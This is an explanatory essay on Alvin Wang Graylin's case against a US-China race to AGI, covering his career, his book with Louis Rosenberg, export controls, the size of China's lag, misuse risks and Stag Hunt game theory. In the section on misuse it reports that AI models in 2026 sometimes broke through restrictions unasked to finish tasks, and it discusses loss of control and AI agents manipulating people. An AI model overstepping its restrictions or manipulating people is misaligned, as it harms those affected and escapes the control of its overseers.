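# Alvin Wang Graylin's case against a US-China AI arms race

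## Who is Alvin Wang Graylin, and how did he come to write about AI?

Alvin Wang Graylin is an American technology executive who writes and speaks about artificial intelligence (AI) and the US-China rivalry over it. He argues that neither country can gain a lasting advantage by building advanced AI first, that trying to do so is dangerous and wasteful, and that the two governments should instead set up joint research and safety institutions. People listen to him mainly because he spent about two decades running technology businesses in China. Chas Freeman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Sino-American Relations*, a short speech introducing him to a Washington audience, called him "that rare American" who understands AI and also keeps up with the Chinese industry. Freeman, a retired ambassador, was not a neutral source, since he also said he found the case for cooperation convincing.

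Graylin objects to a race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions vary, but the term usually means AI that can do the cognitive work of an ordinary professional. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he defines it similarly, as intelligence equal to the average person's, enough to replace people in white-collar jobs. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Some policymakers and AI developers expect AGI to improve itself so fast that superintelligence soon follows. They conclude that whoever gets there first will hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that its holder could dominate all rivals, perhaps permanently. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how these ideas took hold in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT.

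An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Most Chinese developers release models this way, while the leading American laboratories keep their best ones closed. Graylin usually calls open-weight models "open-source", using the term loosely, since developers who publish the parameters often do not release the training data.

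### Engineering, start-ups and HTC

Graylin took a first degree in electrical engineering at the University of Washington and then two master's degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one in electrical engineering and computer science and one in business, according to *Alvin W. Graylin*, his profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where he is now a fellow. He started early on both of his later subjects, AI and virtual reality. He studied neural networks, the family of programs behind today's AI, as an undergraduate, and in the early 1990s he did virtual reality research under Tom Furness at the Human Interface Technology Lab.

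He went on to senior roles at Intel, IBM and the cybersecurity company Trend Micro, and founded four venture-backed start-ups. Descriptions of those start-ups have changed over the years, with the emphasis following the market. A 2021 conference biography from iLRN put them in "the mobile and internet spaces" and listed search, advertising technology, big data and digital media. The Stanford profile lists conversational AI, augmented reality and social media, and Freeman spoke of at least four companies involved in developing AI. In a February 2024 podcast interview, Voices of VR's *"Our Next Reality" Book Debates Future of XR + AI*, Graylin himself counted three in AI and one in immersive technology. These accounts can all be true, since a search engine that understands ordinary sentences is both a mobile product and an AI product, but it would be misleading to think of the start-ups as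 four AI laboratories.

Graylin still draws on a story from his search business. In 2005 his company was supplying natural-language search to all three Chinese mobile carriers, and by his account they used it to lay off 30% of their call-centre staff. He told Voices of VR that technology was bound to have such effects. The story comes from the vendor and has no supporting figures, but it explains why he talked about AI and office jobs well before most executives did.

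Graylin was China president of HTC, the Taiwanese maker of smartphones and Vive virtual reality headsets, from 2016 to 2023 and then a global vice-president, according to Metaverse Safety Week's *Alvin Wang Graylin*, a speaker's biography. He also headed the Virtual Reality Venture Capital Alliance, an investors' group. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, from mid-2026, he says he worked in China for most of the past 20 years and returned to the United States "a couple years ago". He was therefore living in China when Washington began restricting sales of chips and chipmaking tools to Chinese companies, and he cites what friends in the Chinese semiconductor industry told him at the time as evidence of how those restrictions worked out.

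Published biographies disagree about Graylin's current titles. He is a digital fellow at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, though some profiles name the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI instead, and Lawfare's *Alvin Wang Graylin* lists both. The Asia Society, a New York institution focused on relations between Asia and the United States, calls him an honorary senior fellow on technology at its Center for China Analysis. Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Alvin Wang Graylin* adds "non-resident", and other pages shorten the title to "senior fellow". The biographies differ most on his teaching. The Stanford and Chicago profiles list him as a lecturer at MIT, whereas Lawfare, the Council on Foreign Relations and The Cipher Brief's *Alvin W. Graylin* call him a professor of AI and technology policy at the University of Washington. Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, says only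 that he teaches the subject there, which is the safer wording.

### *Our Next Reality*

Graylin was still at HTC when he and Louis Rosenberg wrote *Our Next Reality* (2024), the book that took him from headsets towards AI policy. Rosenberg built an early mixed-reality system for the US Air Force in 1992 and 1993, founded the virtual reality company Immersion, and now runs Unanimous AI, whose software connects people so they can make decisions as a group. Neal Stephenson, the novelist who coined the word "metaverse", wrote the foreword.

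The book's thesis is that AI and immersive computing depend on each other. Immersive computing covers virtual reality, which replaces what the wearer sees, and augmented reality, which lays digital objects over the real surroundings. A headset needs AI to scan a room, follow the eyes and hands, and recognise speech. Graylin also blames slow headset sales largely on a shortage of content, which AI can now produce far more cheaply. In turn, he thinks immersive computing could help people who lose their jobs to AI by giving them an outlet in building and owning virtual worlds. He uses "metaverse" to mean little more than a three-dimensional internet, while Rosenberg expects something closer to the physical world with digital content added.

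Graylin and Rosenberg built the book as a debate, with Graylin taking the hopeful side and Rosenberg the wary one. Both told Voices of VR that this exaggerates their differences, and Rosenberg is the more optimistic about how soon people will give up phone screens for eyewear. Rosenberg's main near-term fear is what he calls the AI manipulation problem, in which artificial agents that look and sound human, and read people better than people can read them, persuade people on behalf of whichever company or government controls the agents. The agents could do this without being conscious. Graylin accepts this and adds two dangers, the misuse of AI to make weapons and the displacement of perhaps 10 to 40% of the population from work, or more.

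Graylin and Rosenberg disagree about superintelligence. Graylin thinks that an AI that knows more will also be more compassionate and take a longer view, so the dangerous period comes earlier, when systems are powerful but immature and bad actors can mislead them. Rosenberg calls this wishful thinking. In his example, an AI with interests of its own strips away the atmosphere, without malice, because its solar panels would work better without it. Graylin replied that such a machine would have fusion power, which addresses the example but not the underlying argument. His better reply was that much depends on the objective its makers give it at the start.

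Graylin still defended the claim in about August 2026, in *Virtual Fireside*, an exchange of questions with Grace in the newsletter AI Proem. He cited a study that found a strong correlation between emotional intelligence and compassion, and the rising scores of successive AI models on tests of working out what someone else is thinking. Both are weak evidence. The correlation concerns emotional intelligence, which is narrower than general intelligence, and nothing shows that it would hold in a machine. Rosenberg's manipulator would also need to be good at working out what someone else is thinking.

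The later chapters turn to economics and geopolitics. Graylin expects China to build a national metaverse with over a billion users and perhaps a hundred companies supplying it, and thinks other countries could copy whatever works. He foresees an economy without scarcity or paid labour, in which governments ensure everyone has enough to live on. He thinks a superintelligence might plan that economy and even govern, like the philosopher-king in Plato's *Republic*. When Voices of VR pressed him on this, he partly retreated, saying that an AI that only advised human leaders would already add a great deal. Rosenberg would rather link groups of people into a collective intelligence, so that human values stay inside the system. Graylin doubts that this can keep up with AI, since even a million chess masters voting on each move would lose to a chess program.

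Near the end of that interview, in the passage most important for his later writing, Graylin said that if one country or company reaches AGI first, "we all lose", because the winner will be tempted to use it for its own gain. He wanted the best researchers from China, the United States, Britain, India and elsewhere to pool their computing power and build a single AGI for everyone. He compared this to the Apollo programme rather than the Manhattan Project, which made a bomb, and admitted that it sounded "totally idealistic". The joint laboratory he now proposes for the United States and China grew out of this idea.

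*Our Next Reality* has had few serious reviews. Library Journal gave it a short, favourable notice, saying that general readers and professionals alike would find it thought-provoking. The reviewer also attributes to both Graylin and Rosenberg the view that a conscious AI would probably become compassionate and would not see people as a threat. Rosenberg flatly rejects that view, which is Graylin's, so the reviewer seems to have missed the book's central disagreement. Kent Bye, who hosts the Voices of VR podcast, published a longer and more critical review with his interview. He thought the book was strongest on what AI will do for immersive technology in the near term, and said that it starts "to go off the rails" when it reaches superintelligence and the future of society. His main objection, which is a good one, is that Graylin imagines a world in which everyone has a guaranteed income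 and then recommends choices about technology that make sense only in that world. Under present laws and ownership, the same choices could produce clear winners and losers.

The publisher, John Murray Press, quotes warmer praise on its page for *Our Next Reality*, some of it from people close to the project. Stephenson, who wrote the foreword, also endorsed the book, as did Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and author who contributed to it. Rosenberg's own page for the book adds a recommendation from the president of his company, Unanimous AI.

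### From headsets to foreign policy

Within a year of publication, Graylin was writing about the arms race itself. In January 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (Graylin and Triolo, 2025), which he wrote with Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy. On 21 April he gave a seminar at Stanford, billed in its abstract as offering a way to resolve the conflict "without accidentally destroying the planet" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *The Realities of the U.S.-China AI Arms Race*, 2025). The Washington evening with Freeman followed in May. He also gave a TED talk that year on three possible futures for AI, and public radio's *TED Radio Hour* broadcast a segment with him in December (WRVO, *A tech strategist's take on why the U.S. and China should work*, 2025).

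His fullest policy proposal, *Beyond Rivalry*, appeared in the second volume of the *Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford series of essays on AI and public policy. The programme for the launch on 11 December, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), lists him as a speaker on a panel about power and cooperation and as a contributor alongside the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

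Graylin published more often in 2026. In March the magazine *Capital Insights* ran his essay on philosopher-kings, a theme from the book. In April he and two Stanford colleagues, Elisa Pereira and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, published *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, a study of 51 company deployments and the closest of these works to original field research. Two long essays followed. The Asia Society published his *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* in the spring, and *The AGI Windfall Mirage* appeared on 1 June in his newsletter, *Abundanist*, named after the social order he hopes AI will make possible. He presented the second essay's argument at the SuperAI conference in Singapore and recorded the Council on Foreign Relations interview at about the same time. On 28 July he discussed the race in Chicago with Lindsay Gorman, a former White House adviser on technology and national security.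 The August exchange in AI Proem mentions two further pieces, an opinion article for *Fortune* and one on AI security for the Cipher Brief.

### His interests

Graylin is open about his stake in these questions. In the Asia Society essay, he says he has spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China and leading AI, semiconductor and cybersecurity work in both countries. The 35 years must cover his whole career, since he puts his time working in China at 20 years or less. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, he says he has invested in more than 100 companies and calls himself "a beneficiary of the AI boom, not a bystander".

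These two interests could bias him in different directions. Graylin made his living from trade between the United States and China, so he has reason to want more of it, and he does argue for restarting commercial cooperation. His investments give him reason to promote AI companies, yet in the essay that discloses them he predicts that the leading laboratories will never earn the fortune they are seeking, and he recommends taxes on automation. Those positions appear to go against his financial interests, although cheap open-weight models would benefit many of the start-ups that build on them.

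Experience has changed his mind about trade, at least. He told Grace and Graylin's readers that he had expected commercial ties to steady US-China relations, but that they proved "far weaker than I assumed" because both governments accepted costs that economic theory predicted they would refuse. He still wants the trade, but he now puts more faith in arrangements to guard against dangers that both countries face. In his view, these require each side to recognise its own interest but not to trust the other.

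## Why does he think neither country can win the race?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, equivalent to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night. He says they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then matter as much as the 20- or 30-year technological lead that the American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War, when it lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

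Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead would defeat even nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find hidden submarines and missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. If AI improves itself very quickly, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough, because systems could go from roughly human level to much more capable in that time. The leading country might not need to build the drones first, since it could shut down the other side's forces by hacking.

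He thinks the United States could lose. He expects China to make good enough chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal methods or finished models from badly guarded laboratories. He wants the United States to lead by about two years, partly so that it could pause for six months to make sure it can control its systems. With a lead of only two months, it would be afraid to stop. He thinks a treaty would fail because either side could secretly break it, so the United States should wait until it is clearly winning before offering China a deal.

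According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead that allows "complete world domination". Advocates of racing usually use milder words. In his Asia Society essay, Graylin uses Bostrom's term when he argues against the idea that the race could give one country such a lead.

### The finish line and the single winner

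Graylin says the idea of a race assumes a finish line, and he doesn't think there is one. In his view, AI improves continuously and in many directions at once, no threshold makes whoever crosses it all-powerful, and competitors copy whatever works. He cites the American nuclear monopoly as a precedent, which lasted only four years.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't require a finish line, only progress so fast that a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. Four years is also twice the lead he asks for. The nuclear precedent better supports Graylin in another way, since the United States had the only atomic bombs for those four years and still did not dominate the world.

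Graylin also denies that the winner takes all. He points out that the most popular model in Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. He adds that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few percent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price. He concludes that models are becoming a commodity, and that the advantage will go to whoever uses them best across an economy.

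The commercial evidence mostly supports him. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They add that hardly anyone did valuable work with R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. But popularity is a poor guide to capability, and a market can have many winners even if one country keeps the strongest models. By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the first six places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and in Grace and Graylin, Graylin himself called this "a price story, not a capability story".

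### How far behind is China?

Graylin disputes the remaining assumption, that the United States can preserve its lead by denying China chips. In January 2025 he and Triolo wrote, prematurely, that the capability gap between the two countries had "essentially disappeared". By the spring of 2026 he estimated the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14, and stressed that it had shrunk while Washington was tightening its controls.

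Later measurements come close to his figure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag of open models at about four months in September. Comparing open and closed models only approximates a comparison of China and the United States, but the best open-weight models are Chinese.

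The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Graylin has cited government tests in which the strongest Chinese open model scored about half as much as the leading American one. This weakens one of his examples. When Anthropic's Mythos model attracted attention for its hacking ability, he replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good and already on public sale, so any advantage in cybersecurity was temporary. Because both models are American, the example shows that one laboratory cannot keep a lead over its American rivals for long, but not that China can catch up.

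All these measurements also leave out unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. The leading American developers have stronger models than they have released, so the true gap is probably larger than three months. It is hard to know how much larger, partly because Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

### Could a short lead still decide matters?

A three-month lead matters more when AI is improving faster. Mozilla used data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. On this measure, closed models double their ability every 5.5 months, and open models trail by 4.4 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If AI took over AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, but the lag stayed at 4.4 months, closed models could handle tasks about 21 times as long (2^4.4).

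Task length does not measure military power, and the follower might catch up by copying the leader's methods or automating its own research. Still, the calculation shows why a small gap in months does not refute Aschenbrenner, who thinks a close race is the most dangerous kind. The same data offer Graylin some support, since open models have been doubling their ability every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones.

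Graylin doubts that AI will improve itself so quickly mainly because intelligence needs information. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he imagined a mind with an IQ of a million shut in a room with nothing to watch but game shows. It would know very little about the world. New knowledge requires experiments, which take time and equipment.

Graylin's argument that experiments are the bottleneck is a good objection to the more extravagant claims about weapons. Nobody can design a sensor that finds every submarine without testing it at sea. Aschenbrenner grants this but replies that a leader needs only a few decades' worth of ordinary progress, not godlike inventions. The objection applies less well to AI research, where the experiments run on computers. Chips are the scarce input there, and the United States has far more of them. If Graylin is right about the bottleneck, America's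 advantage in chips matters more than he allows.

He also argues that the American armed forces could not use a short lead. Accrediting a model for national-security work can take them more than 12 months, and Graylin cites reports that they planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that was 20 months old. He says Chinese agencies face far shorter testing delays. If so, China could be using more advanced models in military operations even if its labs were three months behind.

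That seems right for routine military uses such as planning or sorting intelligence. It is less convincing for a weapon that might decide a war, since a government that thought it had one could waive its own rules. Graylin anticipates this objection and says the leading country would then have to launch an untested, all-out surprise attack on China or lose its advantage within weeks or months. Even a successful attack on Chinese infrastructure, he says, would bring devastating retaliation. He thinks fear of such retaliation has kept countries from using nuclear weapons for 80 years.

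Graylin assumes that the victim could still retaliate, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would take that ability away. With a lead of several years, Aschenbrenner could be right, because there would be time to build the sensors, drones and interceptors. A lead of three months would leave time to build very little, so his argument for a lead that short depends mostly on hacking, which is also where American models are furthest ahead. Graylin has the stronger argument about physical weapons, but he has not shown that a few months could never matter in cyberspace.

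Some advocates of racing want less than permanent dominance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in late 2024 that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage over its rivals, "even just a temporary one", and then offer them a share of the benefits if they stop competing. Showing that no lead lasts does not refute this proposal. Triolo responds to it more directly in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), saying that its supporters misunderstand how great powers behave. A government that thinks its rival is close to AGI may attack data centres first, and Beijing might move against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips. Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to strike first, but his plan depends on China giving in anyway. Political forecasts like this one have been his weakest. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds him more convincing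 on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

### Is China running the same race?

Graylin thinks the United States is racing towards a goal that China has not chosen. He distinguishes four contests, over raw capability, military power, innovation and the spread of each country's technology. He says Washington concentrates on the first two and Beijing on the last two. He accepts that in the military contest one side's gain is the other's loss.

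His main evidence is AI Plus, the plan that China's State Council published in August 2025 to bring AI into every industry. The plan focuses on diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use, rather than on building the most capable model. Graylin said in the Council on Foreign Relations interview that it aims to reach 70% of industry within four or five years and 90% within nine or ten. He thinks only one or two Chinese laboratories share Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI. AI use in China has grown. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao passed 100 million daily users, and he says that China's daily consumption of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, rose a thousandfold in two years.

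Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* supports the general picture, finding that Chinese developers compete on things other than raw capability. But it attributes this to constraints on the industry as well as to government policy. If Chinese companies focus on cheap, useful models partly because they lack chips, they might join the race for AGI once they have enough.

Grace, Graylin's partner in the AI Proem exchange, thinks many Chinese laboratories are already interested in AGI. She says the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are all serious about it, and that Alibaba now talks publicly about superintelligence. Moonshot's founder calls his team "stubborn AGI purists". In her view, it was truer two years ago that Chinese laboratories were uninterested in AGI.

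Graylin went further in the same exchange and said, wrongly, that China "isn't running a race narrative at all". President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must "win the advantage" in AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025). AI Plus also calls AI "a new focus of international competition", as Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford*, reported a Chinese academic's warning that the country must overhaul its system of innovation or lose power, perhaps even over Taiwan. None of this contradicts Graylin's narrower claim that Beijing puts more weight on adoption than Washington does.

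### Have export controls backfired?

The United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and has tightened them several times since. Graylin thinks China has learned to do without American technology because of these controls. "Every fence that we've erected taught them how to climb better," he told the Council on Foreign Relations.

Graylin's favourite example is DeepSeek. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about a thousand chips for trading and found little use for them after Beijing restricted that kind of trading. He says American visa policy then kept the best Chinese graduates at home, where DeepSeek could hire them. Because the company could buy only weakened versions of American chips, it had to make its models more efficient. For example, it divided a large model into many smaller parts and ran only a few at a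 time. It also stored the model's numbers less precisely.

He tells a similar story about chipmakers. His friends in the Chinese industry told him that the government called them the day after new sanctions to ask whether they needed money, and offered to find them customers. Later rules required data centres to buy some of their chips from domestic suppliers. This gave companies whose products were three to five years behind the income to improve them. By mid-2026, he says, a Chinese food-delivery company had trained a very large model entirely on chips from Huawei, China's leading supplier, and the model was only a few months behind the best American ones.

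The pattern is plausible, though the part about the telephone calls rests on what his friends told him. The gap narrowed while the controls were in force, but it might have narrowed as much or more without them. Beijing had its own reasons to want a domestic chip industry, and a company that invents efficient methods with few chips might do even better with many.

Graylin's most striking evidence is how China responded when the United States relented and allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell it the H200. By Graylin's estimate, the H200 performs about twice as well as anything Huawei makes. Beijing required companies to get approval before buying it, and in the spring of 2026 Graylin cited remarks by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had sold none. Graylin concludes that China values independence more than reaching AGI a few months sooner, since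 a country racing to get there first would have bought every chip it could.

He is probably right about Beijing's priorities, but the episode complicates his argument. He also writes that Beijing's restrictions on buying Nvidia chips are slowing China's own laboratories. If so, Washington's controls on selling them presumably do too. And if China now refuses the chips to protect Huawei, lifting those controls would not restore the Chinese dependence on American chips that he regrets losing.

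### The case for keeping the controls

Amodei drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He saw its efficiency as part of a steady fall in the cost of AI that benefits every developer. Companies spend the savings on building better models, so he argued that the side with more chips gains more from each improvement. Export controls would therefore help decide whether the United States alone or both countries had the most powerful systems. In May 2025, his colleague Jack Clark said that DeepSeek might be a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies must stay ahead because AI will soon be able to alter the balance of power among nations. Anthropic sells AI and competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in the outcome, as Graylin says of the leading laboratories generally.

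America has a large lead in chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, and that the American chips would be more powerful. It adds that the total matters less than whether China can concentrate enough of its chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that export controls and a shortage of capital hold Chinese laboratories back, and that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power counted.

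The chip shortage also hinders diffusion, which Graylin considers China's strength, since a country needs enough computing power to run AI across its factories and hospitals. Grace reports that when Kimi K3 became popular in 2026, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time because it was running short of chips.

Graylin answers that more computing power brings diminishing returns. He estimates that ten times as much might halve a model's error rate, while changing one line of code might bring a fivefold or tenfold gain. Aschenbrenner agrees that better methods account for at least half of progress. But American laboratories can also adopt better methods, especially those that Chinese laboratories have published, and run them on more chips. Graylin's point explains how China has stayed close with less computing power, but it gives little reason to doubt that having less is a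 handicap.

Triolo's better answer is about timing. In The Cairo Review he notes that some supporters of the controls now say a clear American advantage could take a decade to appear. If AGI is only a few years away, as Anthropic and OpenAI suggest, that advantage would come too late, and by then China's chip industry would have made great progress. He adds that the controls have already cost chip companies in America and allied countries hundreds of billions of dollars. The timing argument is a serious problem for anyone who believes both that AGI is near and that controls work slowly, but less so for those who, like Clark, think the controls are already holding DeepSeek back.

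Graylin would keep export controls on technology with real military uses or uses in weapons of mass destruction, but drop the attempt to stop China from developing any advanced AI. He expects the United States to gain from Chinese progress, because Chinese developers publish their models and American companies can build on them, as Cursor did when it based a coding model on Kimi K2.5. He concedes that the restrictions on chipmaking tools have limited Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in the near term, and that Chinese alternatives are still one or two generations behind. In a war, he says, controls might allow time to strengthen defences and coordinate with allies. He also acknowledges that officials may have intelligence he has not seen.

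Advanced AI chips have no separate military version, so the same chips can train a medical assistant or a system for finding weaknesses in a power grid. Triolo counters that the companies building China's best models are civilian and have few or no links to the armed forces. But Graylin acknowledges that the Chinese state can direct those companies when it believes vital national interests are at stake, and he does not explain how an export official would tell which chips to let through. His expectation of sharing in Chinese progress is also less secure than it was. In the summer of 2026 he told Grace and Graylin's readers that China's commerce ministry was consulting companies about limits on foreign downloads of their most advanced models.

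## What does he fear most, and what would he put in place of the race?

Graylin's alternative to the race starts from dangers that he thinks threaten both countries. In his Asia Society essay, he names the four biggest: misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, mass job losses, the concentration of economic power, and military conflicts getting out of control. He calls misuse a bigger and more certain threat than an attack by a rival state, but gives no argument for the order of the other three.

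Graylin put the chance that hackers and terrorists will use AI to cause instability at 100%. He leaves loss of control, in which an AI pursues its own aims and people cannot stop it, off the list. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that there is a "non-zero chance" of a "terminator scenario" but that he considers it less likely.

Graylin worries more about terrorists than governments because governments fear retaliation. A terrorist may not care about retaliation, or may even want the recognition. Graylin also draws on his years in cybersecurity, where a software flaw is most dangerous on the day someone discovers it, because attackers can use it before anyone has fixed it.

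This is a good reason to worry more about terrorists than about a Chinese attack. It is a much weaker reason to worry more about terrorists than about loss of control, because Graylin compares those two dangers by likelihood and not by the size of the harm. A 1% chance of an AI killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than 20,000 times the number killed in the September 2001 attacks. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists loss of control to rogue AIs as one of three catastrophic risks, along with chaos caused by weak actors and the concentration of power among strong ones.

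Misuse and loss of control have also become harder to tell apart. In 2026, AI models sometimes broke through restrictions, unasked, to finish a task. A model that does this can cause the same damage as a hacker without anyone directing the attack. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* adds that in June Anthropic released internal data on models that had begun to help build their successors. These developments make the problem of loss of control harder to put off, though they don't make a catastrophe likely.

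### Three futures

Graylin gave a more dramatic version of his fears in his November 2025 TED talk, *3 Possible Futures for AI*, which named each future after a film or television series. In the Elysium future, the big laboratories gain control of government and create "a class of trillionaires and everybody else". In the Mad Max future, the AI race turns into an AI war, then a conventional war and possibly a nuclear one. In the Star Trek future, countries share the technology. In the series, a rational alien species called the Vulcans brings humanity advanced technology that ends scarcity, and Graylin hopes AI can do the same.

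He said on TED Radio Hour's *Who is really shaping the future of AI?* (2025) that Elysium was the most likely of the three, and that a war could begin over Taiwan. He also said that influential people in Washington had told him war was inevitable, and that senior people had said America would have lost if China cured cancer. He named none of them, so it is hard to know how common such views are.

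The villains in the three futures are companies and governments, not terrorists or rogue machines, and Graylin thinks the companies encourage the governments. According to Academic English UK's *3 possible futures for AI* (2026), a teaching sheet based on the talk, he compares the AI industry to arms manufacturers that point to a foreign enemy to win money and lighter regulation.

John Ruwitch, an NPR reporter who covered China for years, partly agreed with Graylin on the same radio programme, but thought there was more to the race than business. A venture capitalist had told him that American companies discussed pausing together to set some rules, and that the conversation turned to national security once DeepSeek released R1. If that is right, fear of China helped to end a discussion about slowing down, as well as giving companies a useful argument.

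### The trouble with open weights

Graylin's fear of misuse conflicts with his enthusiasm for open-weight models. He praises Chinese developers for publishing theirs and wants American laboratories to release models of comparable quality. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a suspicious user or withdraw the model, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the model. Graylin points out that Chinese laboratories cannot track in detail how people use their models, though he says so while discussing whether companies copy one another. He also says people have made about 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone who can retrain a model can try to remove its safeguards.

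Graylin argues that the tools for designing biological weapons are already publicly available. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has only 93 million parameters and runs on a laptop. He thinks would-be weapon makers still lack dangerous recipes and data, so he objects to an American programme that opens the national laboratories' data to private AI companies. He would also control the machines that synthesise biological material.

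AlphaFold is a poor example because predicting a protein's shape is very different from coaching a novice through making and spreading a virus, which a general model might do. Controlling the machines is a better answer, but it has no equivalent in cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only a computer. The best defence there is to repair flaws before open models become good enough to exploit them. Defenders have some months to do this because open models lag in cybersecurity, and a rule delaying the release of the most capable open models could give them more time.

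### Which game are the two countries playing?

Graylin says Washington treats the rivalry as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. He prefers the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, which feeds each of them for a month, or hunt hares separately, which feeds each for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. With a month as four weeks, one hunter's food supply looks like this:

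| | The other hunts the stag | The other hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt the stag | 4 weeks | 0 weeks |
| Hunt hares | 1 week | 1 week |

If the chance that the other hunter joins in is *p*, hunting the stag brings an average of 4*p* weeks of food, while hunting hares brings one week for certain. The stag is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one in four. The threshold rises with the harm a deserted hunter suffers. If he lost the equivalent of five weeks' food instead of just getting none, *p* would have to exceed two in three. A country that held back while its rival raced ahead might think its losses were of that kind.

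Graylin compares superintelligence to a stag and practical uses of ordinary AI to hares. He says the United States is chasing the stag while China collects hares. He recommends that both hunt hares first and pursue superintelligence together later, when they know more about controlling it. The comparison is awkward because he describes the American stag as a promise of permanent dominance, and two countries cannot dominate each other. For them to hunt it together, the stag would have to be a safe superintelligence that benefits both.

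Race advocates would also deny that it takes two hunters to kill the stag. Suppose a lone hunter had a chance *s* of killing it and kept all eight weeks of meat. Hunting alone would bring him 8*s* weeks of meat on average. That is better than hunting hares if *s* is more than one in eight, and better than sharing the stag with a willing partner if *s* is more than one in two. Aschenbrenner thinks America's chance of succeeding alone is good, and Graylin thinks it is close to zero. The game can't settle that disagreement, because choosing its payoffs already means assuming a value for *s*.

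Graylin concedes that a repeated Stag Hunt fits only the commercial side of the rivalry, and that national security is closer to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This is a large concession, because security is the main argument for racing. He argues that repetition still makes cooperation possible, and calls tit-for-tat "the mathematically optimal strategy". A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other side's previous move.

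Tit-for-tat often does well, but no strategy is best against every opponent. Constant cheating earns more than tit-for-tat against someone who always cooperates. Two tit-for-tat players can also end up taking turns punishing each other after a single misread move, which is a serious weakness when the moves include secret training runs.

Repetition also helps only if the players expect the game to go on. Suppose each side earns 3 points a round when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, while a side that cheats alone earns 5. Cheating gains 2 points immediately, then loses 2 in every later round if the other side never cooperates again. The cheater comes out ahead on average if the chance of another round is below one half. Countries that expected AGI to end the game soon would therefore have reason to cheat now. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner, Alvin Moon and Jason Matheny reach a similar conclusion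 in an essay in the same volume as Graylin's *Beyond Rivalry*. According to *The Digitalist Papers* (Greenwood, 2025), a summary compiled with an AI agent, they find cooperation stable when AGI is unlikely to appear in any given period and fragile when it seems near.

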